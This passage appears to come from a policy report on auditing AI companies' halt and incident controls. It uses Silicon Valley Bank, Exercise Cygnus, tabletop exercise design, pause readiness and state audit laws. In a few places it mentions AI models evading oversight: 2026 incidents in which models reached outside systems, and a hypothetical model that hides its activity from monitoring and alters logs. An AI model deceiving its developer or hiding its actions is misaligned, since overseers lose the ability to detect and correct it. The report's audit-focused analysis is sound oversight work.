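Management borrowed more and began looking for more lenders that would accept the bank's bonds as collateral, though it had not finished by March. In October it also changed two assumptions in the stress test. Changing the first, about the cash needed for loans the bank had promised but not yet paid out, lowered the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion. Changing the second, about the cash needed to make payments during the business day, lowered it by about $5 billion more. Together, the changes would have reduced the August shortfall of $18 billion by about $13 billion without adding to the bank's reserves.

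The reviewers could not establish why management made these changes, and the first version of a new model may well be too cautious. However, examiners who looked at the test in early 2023 provisionally found another assumption too optimistic. The bank had assumed, without enough support, that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come after the first 30 days. Moving them into that period would have added up to $27 billion to the 30-day outflow.

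The other limit the bank breached was on how far its estimated "economic value of equity" could fall if interest rates rose. This is the present value of its assets minus that of its deposits and other debts. The bank was in breach intermittently from 2017, and for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. In April 2022, management began to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer.

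Suppose, for example, that a bank has $200 billion of assets, which lose 4% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point, and $180 billion of deposits. If it assumes that the deposits will stay for about two years at the old, low rate, the rise also reduces the value of that liability by about 2%, or $3.6 billion. The bank's estimated loss is then $8 billion minus $3.6 billion, or $4.4 billion, which is 22% of its $20 billion of equity. If it assumes three years instead, the estimated loss falls to $2.6 billion, or 13%. Changing the assumption would bring the bank under a 15% limit without any change in its assets.

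Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The reviewers considered it poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent and rates were rising fast. The new assumption brought the measure back within the limit only for a while. Over the same months, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

The board's risk committee heard about the interest rate breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. The bank's policy did not say what staff had to report when a breach lasted a long time. Management did not properly alert the board to the cash shortage until November 2022. Early in 2023, it told the directors that the emergency funding plan was still active at its lowest level. So the plan's first trigger had already operated, and an auditor who asked for evidence of the plan in use would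 have received some.

### What an auditor can learn from smaller breaches

Records like these are probably the best evidence about a larger control that has never been triggered, because many of the same people decide how to respond to smaller breaches and larger ones. At an AI company, the smaller breaches might include a safety test finished late, a model that crossed an early alert threshold, a training run larger than its approval allowed, or a week when the company missed its own security standard. For each breach, the auditor should find out who heard about it, how soon, and whether the company then reduced the risk, changed the measurement, granted an exception or just waited.

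Where a company has changed the measurement, the auditor should redo the calculation with the old assumptions, as with a revised danger threshold. The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a company revised its assumptions ten times in two years, and nine of the revisions made its models look safer. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would make the models look safer only about 1% of the time. The pattern can be innocent, for instance if the company deliberately started with cautious assumptions and relaxed them as it learned more. In that case, the changes should be spread over its scheduled reviews, not bunched in the weeks after a breach.

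A company that ignores a breach it could fix in an afternoon is unlikely to obey a rule that requires it to give up a product launch. Promptly fixing every small breach is weaker evidence that a company would obey such a rule, because it might still ignore the rule when obeying means giving up that much.

The auditor should also follow up on known faults. The examiners' finding about the emergency funding plan was still open when the bank failed 16 months later. It was one of 31 open findings, about three times as many as at similar banks. An unrepaired fault should therefore restrict what the company may do. For example, an AI company that can't show it is able to stop a training run could agree not to start a larger one until it can.

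### The last two days

On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise more capital. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that alarmed customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and had asked for another $100 billion by March 10. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, it lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits about 35 times as fast. Its stress test had assessed whether it could get through a month.

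Silicon Valley Bank's emergency funding plan relied partly on the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks that hand over assets as collateral. The bank had placed little collateral there, and in 2022 it did not test its capacity to borrow. Most of the assets it wanted to use were held at other institutions.

*How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*, a Wall Street Journal account published by Fox Business, describes how executives tried to raise emergency funding on March 9. They first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, which lends to its member banks, for $20 billion, but the request was too large and came too late in the day. They then asked the Home Loan Bank to send $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve, but it first had to work out how much to keep as security for its existing loans.

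The executives also tried to send the Federal Reserve $20 billion of assets that BNY Mellon held for the bank, but found that they had missed BNY Mellon's daily cutoff. The chief executive phoned his counterpart at BNY Mellon, who agreed to try anyway. The Federal Reserve then required a test trade before it would accept the real transfer, and did not extend its 4 p.m. Pacific deadline. The bank ended the day about $1 billion short of cash. BNY Mellon's transfer went through the next day, around the time regulators shut the bank.

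An auditor could have listed the cutoff times and conditions in 2022 after a few phone calls, and a trial transfer in a quiet week would probably have dealt with the test trade.

Sources disagree on whether this would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly. Scott and Kortje argue that the bank was solvent and had plenty of collateral, and they partly blame the official lenders' procedures and decisions. California's regulator said it closed the bank for insolvency. The two $20 billion transfers would have covered well under half of the withdrawals waiting on March 10, so a rescue would have needed much more of the bank's assets, at a value the Federal Reserve was willing to accept.

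The failure of First Republic, another California bank, suggests that readiness can delay a collapse. According to GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks*, a report by congressional auditors, First Republic and its two official lenders signed a collateral agreement over the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank closed. First Republic then moved collateral between the lenders several times, with up to about $121 billion available to support borrowing from the Federal Reserve. It failed on May 1, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank, and JPMorgan Chase bought it the same day.

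### What the regulators now want banks to test

In July 2023, US bank regulators, including the FDIC, issued the *Addendum to the Interagency Policy Statement on Funding and Liquidity Risk Management*. They told banks to know the operational steps for each source of emergency funding, including whom to contact and what collateral is available, and to test their borrowing lines regularly. Banks that rely on the discount window should have enough collateral ready and consider borrowing small amounts regularly. The regulators also warned that lenders may withdraw in a crisis, so a plan needs several sources of money.

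A small test loan checks only part of a bank's emergency borrowing process. If a bank already has $50 million of collateral at the Federal Reserve and borrows $1 million against it overnight, staff learn how to make the request and the bank records a pass. Silicon Valley Bank could have passed that test and still been unable to move $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve from another institution before the cutoff. A better test would start late in the day with assets held elsewhere and time how long they take to arrive.

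Silicon Valley Bank was unusual among large banks in not testing its access to Fed loans. Cyprus Mail's *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023), a Reuters analysis, found that most banks with at least $100 billion in assets had tested their access often, while many smaller ones had not. The guidance only encourages tests. The *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026) from Senator Warner's office describes a bill that would require them every quarter for banks with more than $100 billion in assets and twice a year for those with between $10 billion and $100 billion. Regulators would also have to give banks credit for successful tests.

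### A readiness test for a long training pause

Banks need cash within hours, whereas an AI company that pauses training has to hold out for months. The company can still use the same approach by listing everything it would need during a pause and testing each item on an ordinary day. Anthropic promised in 2023 to plan its finances for a pause, but a company could also run out of things other than money.

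| What has to be ready | What the auditor does | A fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority | Picks a current training run, asks who may stop it, and compares the signed document with the computer permissions | The head of safety may order a stop but may not approve its cost |
| Deputies | Picks 20 past dates at random and checks where the decision-maker and the deputy were | Both were on the same flight |
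| Reachable decision-makers | Phones at unannounced hours and stops the clock once someone with authority has logged in | She answers at once, but can approve a stop only from the office |
| Cash | Recalculates how long the money would last without a new model | The forecast includes money that depends on a release |
| Contracts | Lists what each large supplier, customer and investor could do after 30, 90 and 180 days of delay | A cloud partner may cancel after 60 days |
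| Work for staff | Asks each team for its first two weeks of tasks and moves one team for a few days | The plan says "safety research", but nobody has time to supervise it |
| Work for chips | Runs a sample of the substitute jobs | Half of them need the model whose training has stopped |
| Customer notices | Invents a pause and times how long staff and lawyers take to approve the message | The draft promises a restart date that nobody can know |

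Deputies help less than they seem to, because both people can be out of reach for the same reason. If each is out of reach 10% of the time, independently, both will be out of reach 1% of the time, or just under four days a year. If both also go on a five-day company retreat each year, somewhere without a signal, that time more than doubles.

The cash check needs the most work. Suppose a company expects to have $6 billion and to spend $600 million a month more than it earns, so its money would last ten months. During a pause, some customers leave for newer models and most computing bills continue, which raises the monthly loss to $700 million and leaves eight and a half months. The auditor then reads the contracts and finds that a lender requires the company to keep at least $3 billion in the bank, which cuts the time to just over four months. Investors will pay $2 billion of the expected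 $6 billion only when the next model is released, so without that release the company has about six weeks.

The finance team's forecast may be accurate, but it assumes the model is released that year, so it doesn't show whether the company could afford a pause. The auditor should ask for separate forecasts for pauses of three, six and twelve months, and have someone outside the finance team check which payments depend on a release. These payment terms are much easier to change before signing a contract than during a pause. For instance, a company could ask its cloud partner for the right to postpone part of its computing order if it halts training for safety reasons. The partner will probably charge for this, and the price would give the board a rough idea of what being able to pause is worth.

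Idle chips also put pressure on managers. At $2 an hour each, 50,000 of them cost $2.4 million a day, and that figure will come up at every meeting about whether to restart. Using the chips for other useful work makes the wait easier, as long as that work isn't the paused training relabeled.

An announcement can set off a second emergency, so the notices need more care than they usually get. Silicon Valley Bank's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits after it announced a plan to raise capital that it had not yet carried out. People interviewed by the inspector general's staff thought the bank should have announced completed actions rather than intentions. An AI company should likewise be able to say what it has stopped, which services still work and when it will give its next update. It should also decide in advance whom to tell first, since a supplier that learns of a pause from the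 news may assume the worst and ask for payment up front.

The auditor should repeat the checks every year and after any large change, such as a new cloud contract or a round of investment. Most of the checks take a few days and interrupt little work.

### Whether a company that can stop will stop

On March 9, Silicon Valley Bank's executives were desperate to use their emergency plan but lacked the means. An AI company could easily have the opposite problem. It might have written authority, a year's cash and prepared notices, but a board that doesn't want to stop. Readiness tests show only that the company could act. Tabletop exercises can rehearse the decision itself, but they also have limits.

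Even banks that are ready to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window often hold back. The Richmond Fed explains that they have been reluctant to use it even in a crisis, because others may take it as a sign that they have run out of options. It quotes William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, as saying that using the window for anything but a test means "you effectively have told the world you failed". A developer may similarly fear that if it halts training, investors will conclude that its newest model is dangerous or its plans have gone wrong.

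Regulators want to reduce the stigma of borrowing by making it ordinary. American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants the discount window to be a routine backstop. An AI company might similarly stop a training run for a day every quarter so that halts seem normal. This would help a little, but Demchak's remark suggests it might not help much, because people can tell a test from a real emergency.

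A defender of readiness tests could reasonably reply that removing the practical obstacles to a pause also removes the excuses for not pausing. A board that has been told it can afford a six-month pause can't later claim that a pause would have bankrupted the company. Preparation also lowers the cost of a pause, which can change the board's decision. Directors who would accept a loss of $2 billion to avoid a serious danger might agree to a pause if preparation cut its cost from $3 billion to $1 billion.

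But the most important excuses may not involve money or staff. Silicon Valley Bank's management could call a shortfall "operational", and an AI company can say that a test result is ambiguous. Being ready to stop could even encourage risk if executives argue that they can safely continue because they can stop at any time. The reviewers found that the bank's board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise, and a board could easily treat a readiness checklist the same way.

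An auditor can make the reply more convincing by asking the directors to sign a yearly list of every practical obstacle that would prevent a six-month pause. The company then has to remove each obstacle or explain publicly why it can't. If the trigger occurs and the board refuses to halt, the auditor can compare the reasons in its minutes with the list. If a reason was listed, the company knew about the problem and didn't fix it, and the board needs a much better explanation than "we weren't able to" for any reason that wasn't.

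## Exercise Cygnus and tabletop exercises for AI incidents

In a tabletop exercise, directors can practise the decision to halt by talking through an invented emergency. Britain's pandemic exercises show that such rehearsals can reveal a lot yet lead to little change. In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, the UK government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic and learned that its plans were not good enough. When Covid-19 arrived a little over three years later, the government had still not finished most of the improvements.

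### Three days in October 2016

Exercise Cygnus ran from October 18 to 20. *Annex B*, Public Health England's official report on the exercise, estimates that 957 people took part. They came from government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services. The exercise was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

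Cygnus was more realistic than a tabletop exercise. Staff worked where they would usually work in a pandemic and contacted each other by phone and email. They prepared reports for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of these meetings. Eight people playing journalists rang press officers and wrote stories about what they heard. The main health bodies had prepared with a tabletop exercise, Cygnet, that August.

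The Exercise Cygnus report has four broad findings and 22 detailed lessons. It concludes that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". An auditor could have found the basic faults in a desk review. The national strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Other faults emerged when the simulated deaths and illnesses exceeded what local services could handle. For example, the NHS planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local staff doubted that social care could support them.

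The exercise was a weaker test of how well each organisation performed, because each supplied its own evaluator. The report's list of evaluations received has none for five of the national bodies that took part, including the Treasury and the departments for education and transport. Among participants, 93% agreed that the exercise had identified important issues and lessons, but this measures how useful they found it, and a badly prepared department might also find it very useful.

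### Large flu outbreaks and small coronavirus outbreaks

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 public inquiry that she chairs, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry's timeline for 2003 to 2018 lists 13 exercises, including six on flu and five on coronaviruses. None of them tested a new disease spreading on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials in England held Exercise Alice, about the coronavirus that causes MERS. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

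Cygnus also started in week seven of its scenario, too late to practise detecting the first cases or stopping the virus from spreading. In October 2020, a minister acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, 2020). An AI company's exercise has the same limitation if it opens with the news that a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the players then get no practice at detection or judgement.

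Planners can also hide a weakness by writing a script that assumes it doesn't exist. The briefing for Cygnus players stated that arrangements for ordering protective equipment were in place, that water and power supplies would continue, and that the armed forces were coping. In 2020, some hospitals and care homes ran short of suitable protective equipment, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, later described difficulties in getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. An AI company's script might similarly state that a cloud partner has switched off its copy of the model. An auditor should mark every such statement and ask what evidence the company has for it.

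An auditor can sort the scenarios a company has rehearsed by type of danger, scale and how staff discovered the problem. A company that has rehearsed model theft three times but never a model breaking into outside systems during testing has missed the kind of incident that several developers had in 2026. Hallett recommends letting outside experts challenge the planning of exercises. The auditor could go further and choose the scenario, since managers tend to pick emergencies they already know how to handle.

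### What happened to the 22 lessons

In March 2017, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the findings. According to Hallett, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK in June 2020. Scotland, which kept its own count, had eight incomplete when the pandemic struck.

In a statement in October 2020, a minister nevertheless told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "acted on each". The UK government's *Annex A*, published alongside the Cygnus report, uses similar wording. This can be true even if the work is unfinished, because a department acts on a recommendation as soon as somebody starts work on it. The statement's example is a draft pandemic bill, which gave ministers a starting point for emergency legislation in 2020. The bill was a real benefit of the exercise, but it covered only one recommendation, and a reader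 of the statement could easily have thought that work on the other 21 had progressed as far.

In February 2017, a committee of ministers asked for work on keeping non-essential workers at home, on pandemics with different characteristics, and on more radical ways to control transmission. The board's plan two months later included none of the three. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Hancock told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

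Ministers have a partial defence. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that planning for a no-deal exit left the country "match fit" for Covid-19, in part because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. Hallett also heard that the planning had improved officials' understanding of supply chains. But she found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Organisations have to postpone some work, so an auditor shouldn't treat every late repair as negligence. The auditor should ask whether somebody with authority decided to postpone acting on that particular lesson, knowing what could go wrong in the meantime.

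Checking what happened to the lessons from past exercises is probably the easiest good test of a dormant control, because it needs no new exercise. For example, if an AI company learned from an exercise that nobody could stop a launch while the chief executive was away, an auditor could check whether the company has since fixed that.

| Status of the lesson | What the auditor would need to see |
|---|---|
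| Accepted | Minutes in which managers agree to appoint a deputy |
| Started | A draft letter giving the deputy authority |
| Finished | The signed letter and matching permissions in the launch system |
| Retested | A later exercise in which the deputy stopped a practice launch |

The auditor should report the number of lessons at each stage and treat a lesson as closed only after a successful retest. A single total can still mislead because companies tend to finish the easy repairs first. In the UK, social care remained unaddressed even though officials had flagged it repeatedly. The auditor should also look for repeated findings in older reports. Hallett found that many of the lessons from Cygnus repeated those from the previous decade's exercises. When the same fault appears in three reports, the company has a problem making repairs as well as the fault itself.

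Organisations can't fix the problems an exercise finds if they never hear about them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body brought legal proceedings in 2020, and learned of Exercise Alice in 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that councils would have changed their planning if they had known about issues such as quarantine. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a cloud partner that never learns it was the slowest participant in the last exercise.

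Hallett recommends publishing findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The Cygnus report is dated July 13, 2017, nearly nine months after the exercise. The report on its successor, Exercise Pegasus, may take longer. Live participation in Pegasus had ended by November 4, 2025, with a recovery phase to follow in 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses early findings from the exercise but schedules the full report for winter 2026. A minister explained that the recovery phase was planned for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But an AI company that took a year to write up an exercise could release several models with the same fault in that time. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) restates a promise to publish lessons within six months "to the extent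 possible", a qualifier that would make the promise difficult to breach.

### How to build a tabletop exercise

Planners should start with an objective that the players could fail to meet. The first objective of Cygnus was to exercise pandemic flu plans at local and national levels, so holding the exercise was enough to meet it. Northamptonshire's resilience forum added a better one, to check the assumptions in its mortuary plan. For an AI company, "find out whether the company can lawfully stop a launch without the chief executive" is a much better objective than "improve awareness of the halt procedure", because the answer could be no.

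The planners then write a scenario and a timetable of injects, which are pieces of new information such as a test result, a call from a journalist or a message that contradicts an earlier one. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a step-by-step handbook for planners and warns them not to give it to the players. But players need to know the company's real procedures beforehand. Some Cygnus participants had plans so new that nobody had trained with them, which made it harder to tell a bad plan from an unfamiliar one.

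An observer who does not work for the players should fill in a scoring sheet that the planners wrote before the exercise. The sheet should consist of factual questions, such as "Did anyone with written authority put the launch on hold, and at what time?", because a mark out of five for "leadership" mostly reflects how impressed the observer was.

Having people commit to a position before the most senior person speaks also helps. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) reports on two Dutch tabletop exercises about bird flu, with 22 and 19 experts. Biomedical and social experts first wrote their advice in separate teams, then discussed it in mixed groups. The separate teams disagreed about how urgent the situation was, and the mixed groups exposed blind spots in each discipline. An AI company could have its safety and product teams write down separately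 whether they would launch.

After the exercise, the players should discuss what went wrong while they still remember it. The Cygnus organisers asked for one discussion immediately and another within ten days. The company then needs a list of repairs, each with an owner and a date, and a second exercise to test whether the repairs worked. The second scenario should differ in its details so that players can't succeed just by remembering the first.

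### Two days before a launch

Suppose the AI company with the 48-hour rule about biological weapons is due to launch a model at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The players are the heads of safety and product, a lawyer, the chief operating officer and several directors. The chief executive has agreed to stay away. The exercise takes three hours, and the facilitator announces the time in the scenario with each message.

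| Imaginary time | Message to the players | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | In a small trial, 6 of 10 novices passed a test of weapons knowledge with the model's help, and 3 of 10 passed without it. A larger trial would take nine days. | Whether anyone declares that the rule applies, and which words of the rule they rely on |
| Tuesday, 10:40 | A rival has just released a similar model. | Every argument that mentions the rival, and who changes their mind |
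| Tuesday, 11:30 | The chief executive is at sea without a signal. | Who takes over, under which document, and how long it takes to find it |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | A cloud partner will launch on schedule unless someone with authority cancels by 18:00. | Who believes they have authority, and whether anyone replies in time |
| Wednesday, 17:15 | A text arrives from the chief executive: "Stick to the plan." | Whether the players treat this as an order, and which plan they think she means |
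| Thursday, 09:00 | Four of the nine directors are on a call. | Whether they know that a decision needs five, and what they do without the fifth |

The first result is deliberately ambiguous. If the model gave no help, a gap this large in its favour would still appear by chance nearly one time in five. There may be no correct judgement, but the auditor can see whether the rule specifies what staff should do when they aren't sure.

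Suppose the players talk for 50 minutes and agree that the trial is inconclusive. The rule applies only if tests "show" a danger, so nobody puts the launch on hold or starts the 48-hour clock. After the rival's release, the head of product argues that holding back their own model would no longer make anyone safer. She might be right, but the rule doesn't mention rivals, and only the lawyer points this out. On Wednesday, the players are still looking for the chief operating officer's letter of authority when the cloud partner's deadline passes.

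The model will now reach customers although nobody has decided to release it, and the auditor should put that at the top of the report. The repairs are fairly clear: the company should hold any launch while a result is in doubt, give a deputy signed authority in advance, and change its contract so that the partner needs fresh confirmation before launching. The auditor should also point out that even if staff had started the clock at once, the board's deadline would have fallen exactly at launch.

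To learn whether the rival's release affected the discussion, the auditor could give a second group the same scenario without the release. If that group holds the launch, the auditor has good reason to ask about the release in the interviews. One comparison wouldn't settle whether the release mattered, though, because two groups can differ for many reasons.

### Exercises for AI incidents

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. CISA reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose what the incident was, which is usual for tabletop exercises but prevents outsiders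 from judging how hard the scenario was.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. Testing the draft first was sensible because participants could find faults in the playbook before anyone had to rely on it.

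Both exercises mainly practised how organisations share information and cooperate after an incident. This is useful for escalation across company boundaries, but a company can share information well and still refuse to withdraw its model. A CISA official told Axios that the first exercise explored "threats we are seeing now", whereas planners who want to test a dormant control have to imagine something that staff have not seen yet.

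No major AI developer seems to have published the results of an exercise in pausing training or withdrawing a model. Even Anthropic's former promise to rehearse a pause did not include publishing the results. Developers may have run such exercises privately, and they have good reason to keep some details secret, because a list of unrepaired faults would help an attacker. But a developer could safely publish the date, the type of scenario, the seniority of the participants, and how many faults it found and fixed. If it reported 20 faults one year and 14 still open three years later, outsiders would learn a good deal about how well it fixes faults without seeing the faults themselves.

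### Whether exercises improve real responses

There is little evidence that tabletop exercises improve real responses. Participants' approval, as in Cygnus, is weak evidence. Schreijer's Dutch study, which analysed notes of the discussions and interviews held beforehand, suggests that mixing disciplines may lead to better advice, but none of the experts then faced a real outbreak. The British record contains one clear success, the draft bill, and many lessons that could not have helped because nobody had finished acting on them.

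Tabletop discussion also misses things that people do badly in practice. *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (LampLighter, 2026), a post quoting the news site Ars Technica, describes a study in which actors with make-up and fake symptoms walked into 73 healthcare facilities. About 40% failed the test. In a tabletop exercise, staff would have known from the start that the patient mattered. The drill doesn't show whether earlier tabletop exercises had helped, because that would require comparing facilities that had held them with similar ones that hadn't.

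A company with many teams could run that comparison on itself. It would choose half the teams at random for a tabletop exercise and, some months later, send every team the same surprise alert. If 60% of untrained teams and 80% of trained teams would respond in time, the company would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few AI companies have that many teams with similar duties, and each company has only one board. Several companies could pool their results, but evidence on how exercises affect board decisions will probably always come from a handful of cases.

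The consequences of stopping a launch are the hardest thing to reproduce in a tabletop exercise, as they are with a planted test result. Players are also unusually cooperative in a session set aside to discuss safety. Planners can counter this by telling the head of product to argue for the launch as hard as she would in real life, and by inviting the finance director to say what a delay would cost. This should improve the arguments, but the players will still know that the exercise won't delay the real launch.

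An auditor can therefore learn more from a vote to launch in breach of the rule than from a vote to halt. If the directors vote to halt, the auditor learns that they understand the rule and can reach a decision under it, but not much about what they would do with $1 billion at stake. If they vote to launch even though halting would cost them nothing, the auditor has strong evidence that the control would fail.

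## Audit duties in state laws, the EU code and the White House accord

An AI company could go years without fully acting on the lessons of an exercise, as the UK government did, and few laws require an outsider to check. One exception is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the same kind of developer but don't require audits.

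### What the Illinois auditor has to assess

Summaries of the law differ on what the audit covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of "compliance with AISMA's AI framework requirements" (AISMA is the Act's acronym), which means the auditor checks whether the company did what the Act requires of a framework. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, describes an audit of "compliance with the Frontier AI Framework", the developer's own published document. In that case, the auditor checks whether the company kept the promises in the document, which could include a promise to halt.

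The two descriptions probably differ less than they seem to. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill that both chambers passed, developers have to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" a framework. A company that ignores its own halt rule has not implemented it, so an auditor could ask about the rule under either description. It is less clear what counts as implementing a rule that has never been triggered. The company might say that adopting the text was enough. A stricter auditor would want to see the deputy's signed authority and the matching permissions in the launch system.

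Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their processes are "actually operating as intended". If a halt has never been triggered, the auditor would need a test of it, or would have to report that the company had not demonstrated that the halt works as intended.

### Whether a company can comply with a rule it never used

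Under a literal reading, a company can't break a halt rule until a model crosses the threshold, so until then it complies even if nobody there has ever read the rule.

A run of clean audits is therefore very weak evidence that a company is careful. If the trigger occurs in one year out of 20, and a careless company would fail to halt 60% of the times it occurs, that company would break the rule in 3% of years. Five yearly audits that catch every breach would have an 86% chance of finding none. For a careful company that would fail to halt 5% of the time, the chance of a clean record would be 99%. An outsider who began with even odds that the company was careful or careless should be only about 53% confident that it is careful after five clean audits.

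"We found no breach, and found no evidence that the trigger occurred" is a more accurate conclusion than "the company complied", and the auditor can add what they tested. Carahsoft reports that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, so the wording will matter to outsiders. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. A later auditor could compare the old reports to see how many years in a row the halt went untested.

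The penalties are small for a company of this size. Carahsoft puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. If holding back a model costs a company $20 million a day, the maximum first fine equals about 72 minutes of delay. Managers may well worry more about the published finding than the fine. California's law sets a similar maximum of $1 million per violation and explicitly covers large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't provide for a yearly auditor who could discover such failures.

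The Illinois law will produce records for auditors to check even in a year when no safety control is triggered. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, update the employees who use it every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. An auditor can compare these summaries with the original reports. If an employee reported that a team had skipped a danger test and the summary omits this, the auditor has found a failure of escalation.

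The audit duty might also change before many audits happen. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate federal rules that are equivalent to its own or stricter, and that developers could then meet the Illinois requirements by following those rules. DLA Piper (2026) describes one candidate, a congressional discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

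### Reporting deadlines and when they start

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents. California, whose law has applied since January 2026, allows 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Skadden adds that Illinois gives developers 24 hours to tell law enforcement or a public safety authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

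Most developers will rarely use these procedures. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models reached outside systems, show why an auditor can't just accept a company's claim that nothing was reportable. For each incident, the company should have a dated record of who compared it with the definition and what they concluded.

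The three states' deadlines may not start at the same moment. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, according to Skadden, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident occurred. Carahsoft summarizes this as 72 hours "of learning of it", and a company that wrote its procedure from that summary might wait for confirmation and start days late. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office described a deadline that starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which sounds later than a reasonable belief. A company operating in all three states would be safest counting from the earliest of these points.

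Suppose a model hides some of its activity from monitoring software, lawyers later agree this was a critical safety incident, and the company reports it at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

| Possible start | What happened | Hours until the report |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The software raised an alert | 119 |
| Saturday, 11 a.m. | An engineer wrote to a colleague that the model had altered the logs on purpose | 100 |
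| Monday, 9 a.m. | The head of safety confirmed it | 54 |

The company's own record starts on Monday and shows that it reported 18 hours before the deadline. Under the Illinois test, the clock probably started with Saturday's message, which would make the report 28 hours late. The company's lawyers could argue that one engineer's suspicion is not yet the company's belief. The auditor can't settle that, but can show three outside lawyers the messages in order, without revealing the outcome, and ask each to mark the first point at which they would have had a reasonable belief. If all three choose Saturday, the company needs a different procedure.

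Every company has ordinary security incidents, so the auditor can take the last 20 and measure how long each took to get from the first convincing message to the people who would notify the state. If four took more than 72 hours, the best estimate is that the company would miss the deadline 20% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Because the incidents were real, they are in some ways better evidence than a drill. They are weaker evidence in one respect, since staff may move much faster when an incident is grave.

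A planted case can then test writing the report, which ordinary incidents leave out. It should start on a Friday evening, because a 72-hour deadline that begins at 6 p.m. on Friday expires at 6 p.m. on Monday and gives the company one working day. The controllers should stop the exercise after someone with authority has approved the form and before anyone sends it to the state.

None of these deadlines accounts for how long an incident went unnoticed. Anthropic found one of its 2026 incidents about seven months after it happened. If it had been reportable, a deadline that runs from when the company learns of an incident would have started in August rather than January, and the company could have met that deadline. A company that monitors less also learns of fewer incidents, so it has fewer deadlines to meet. The auditor should therefore state both the time from incident to discovery and the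 time from discovery to report.

### The EU code

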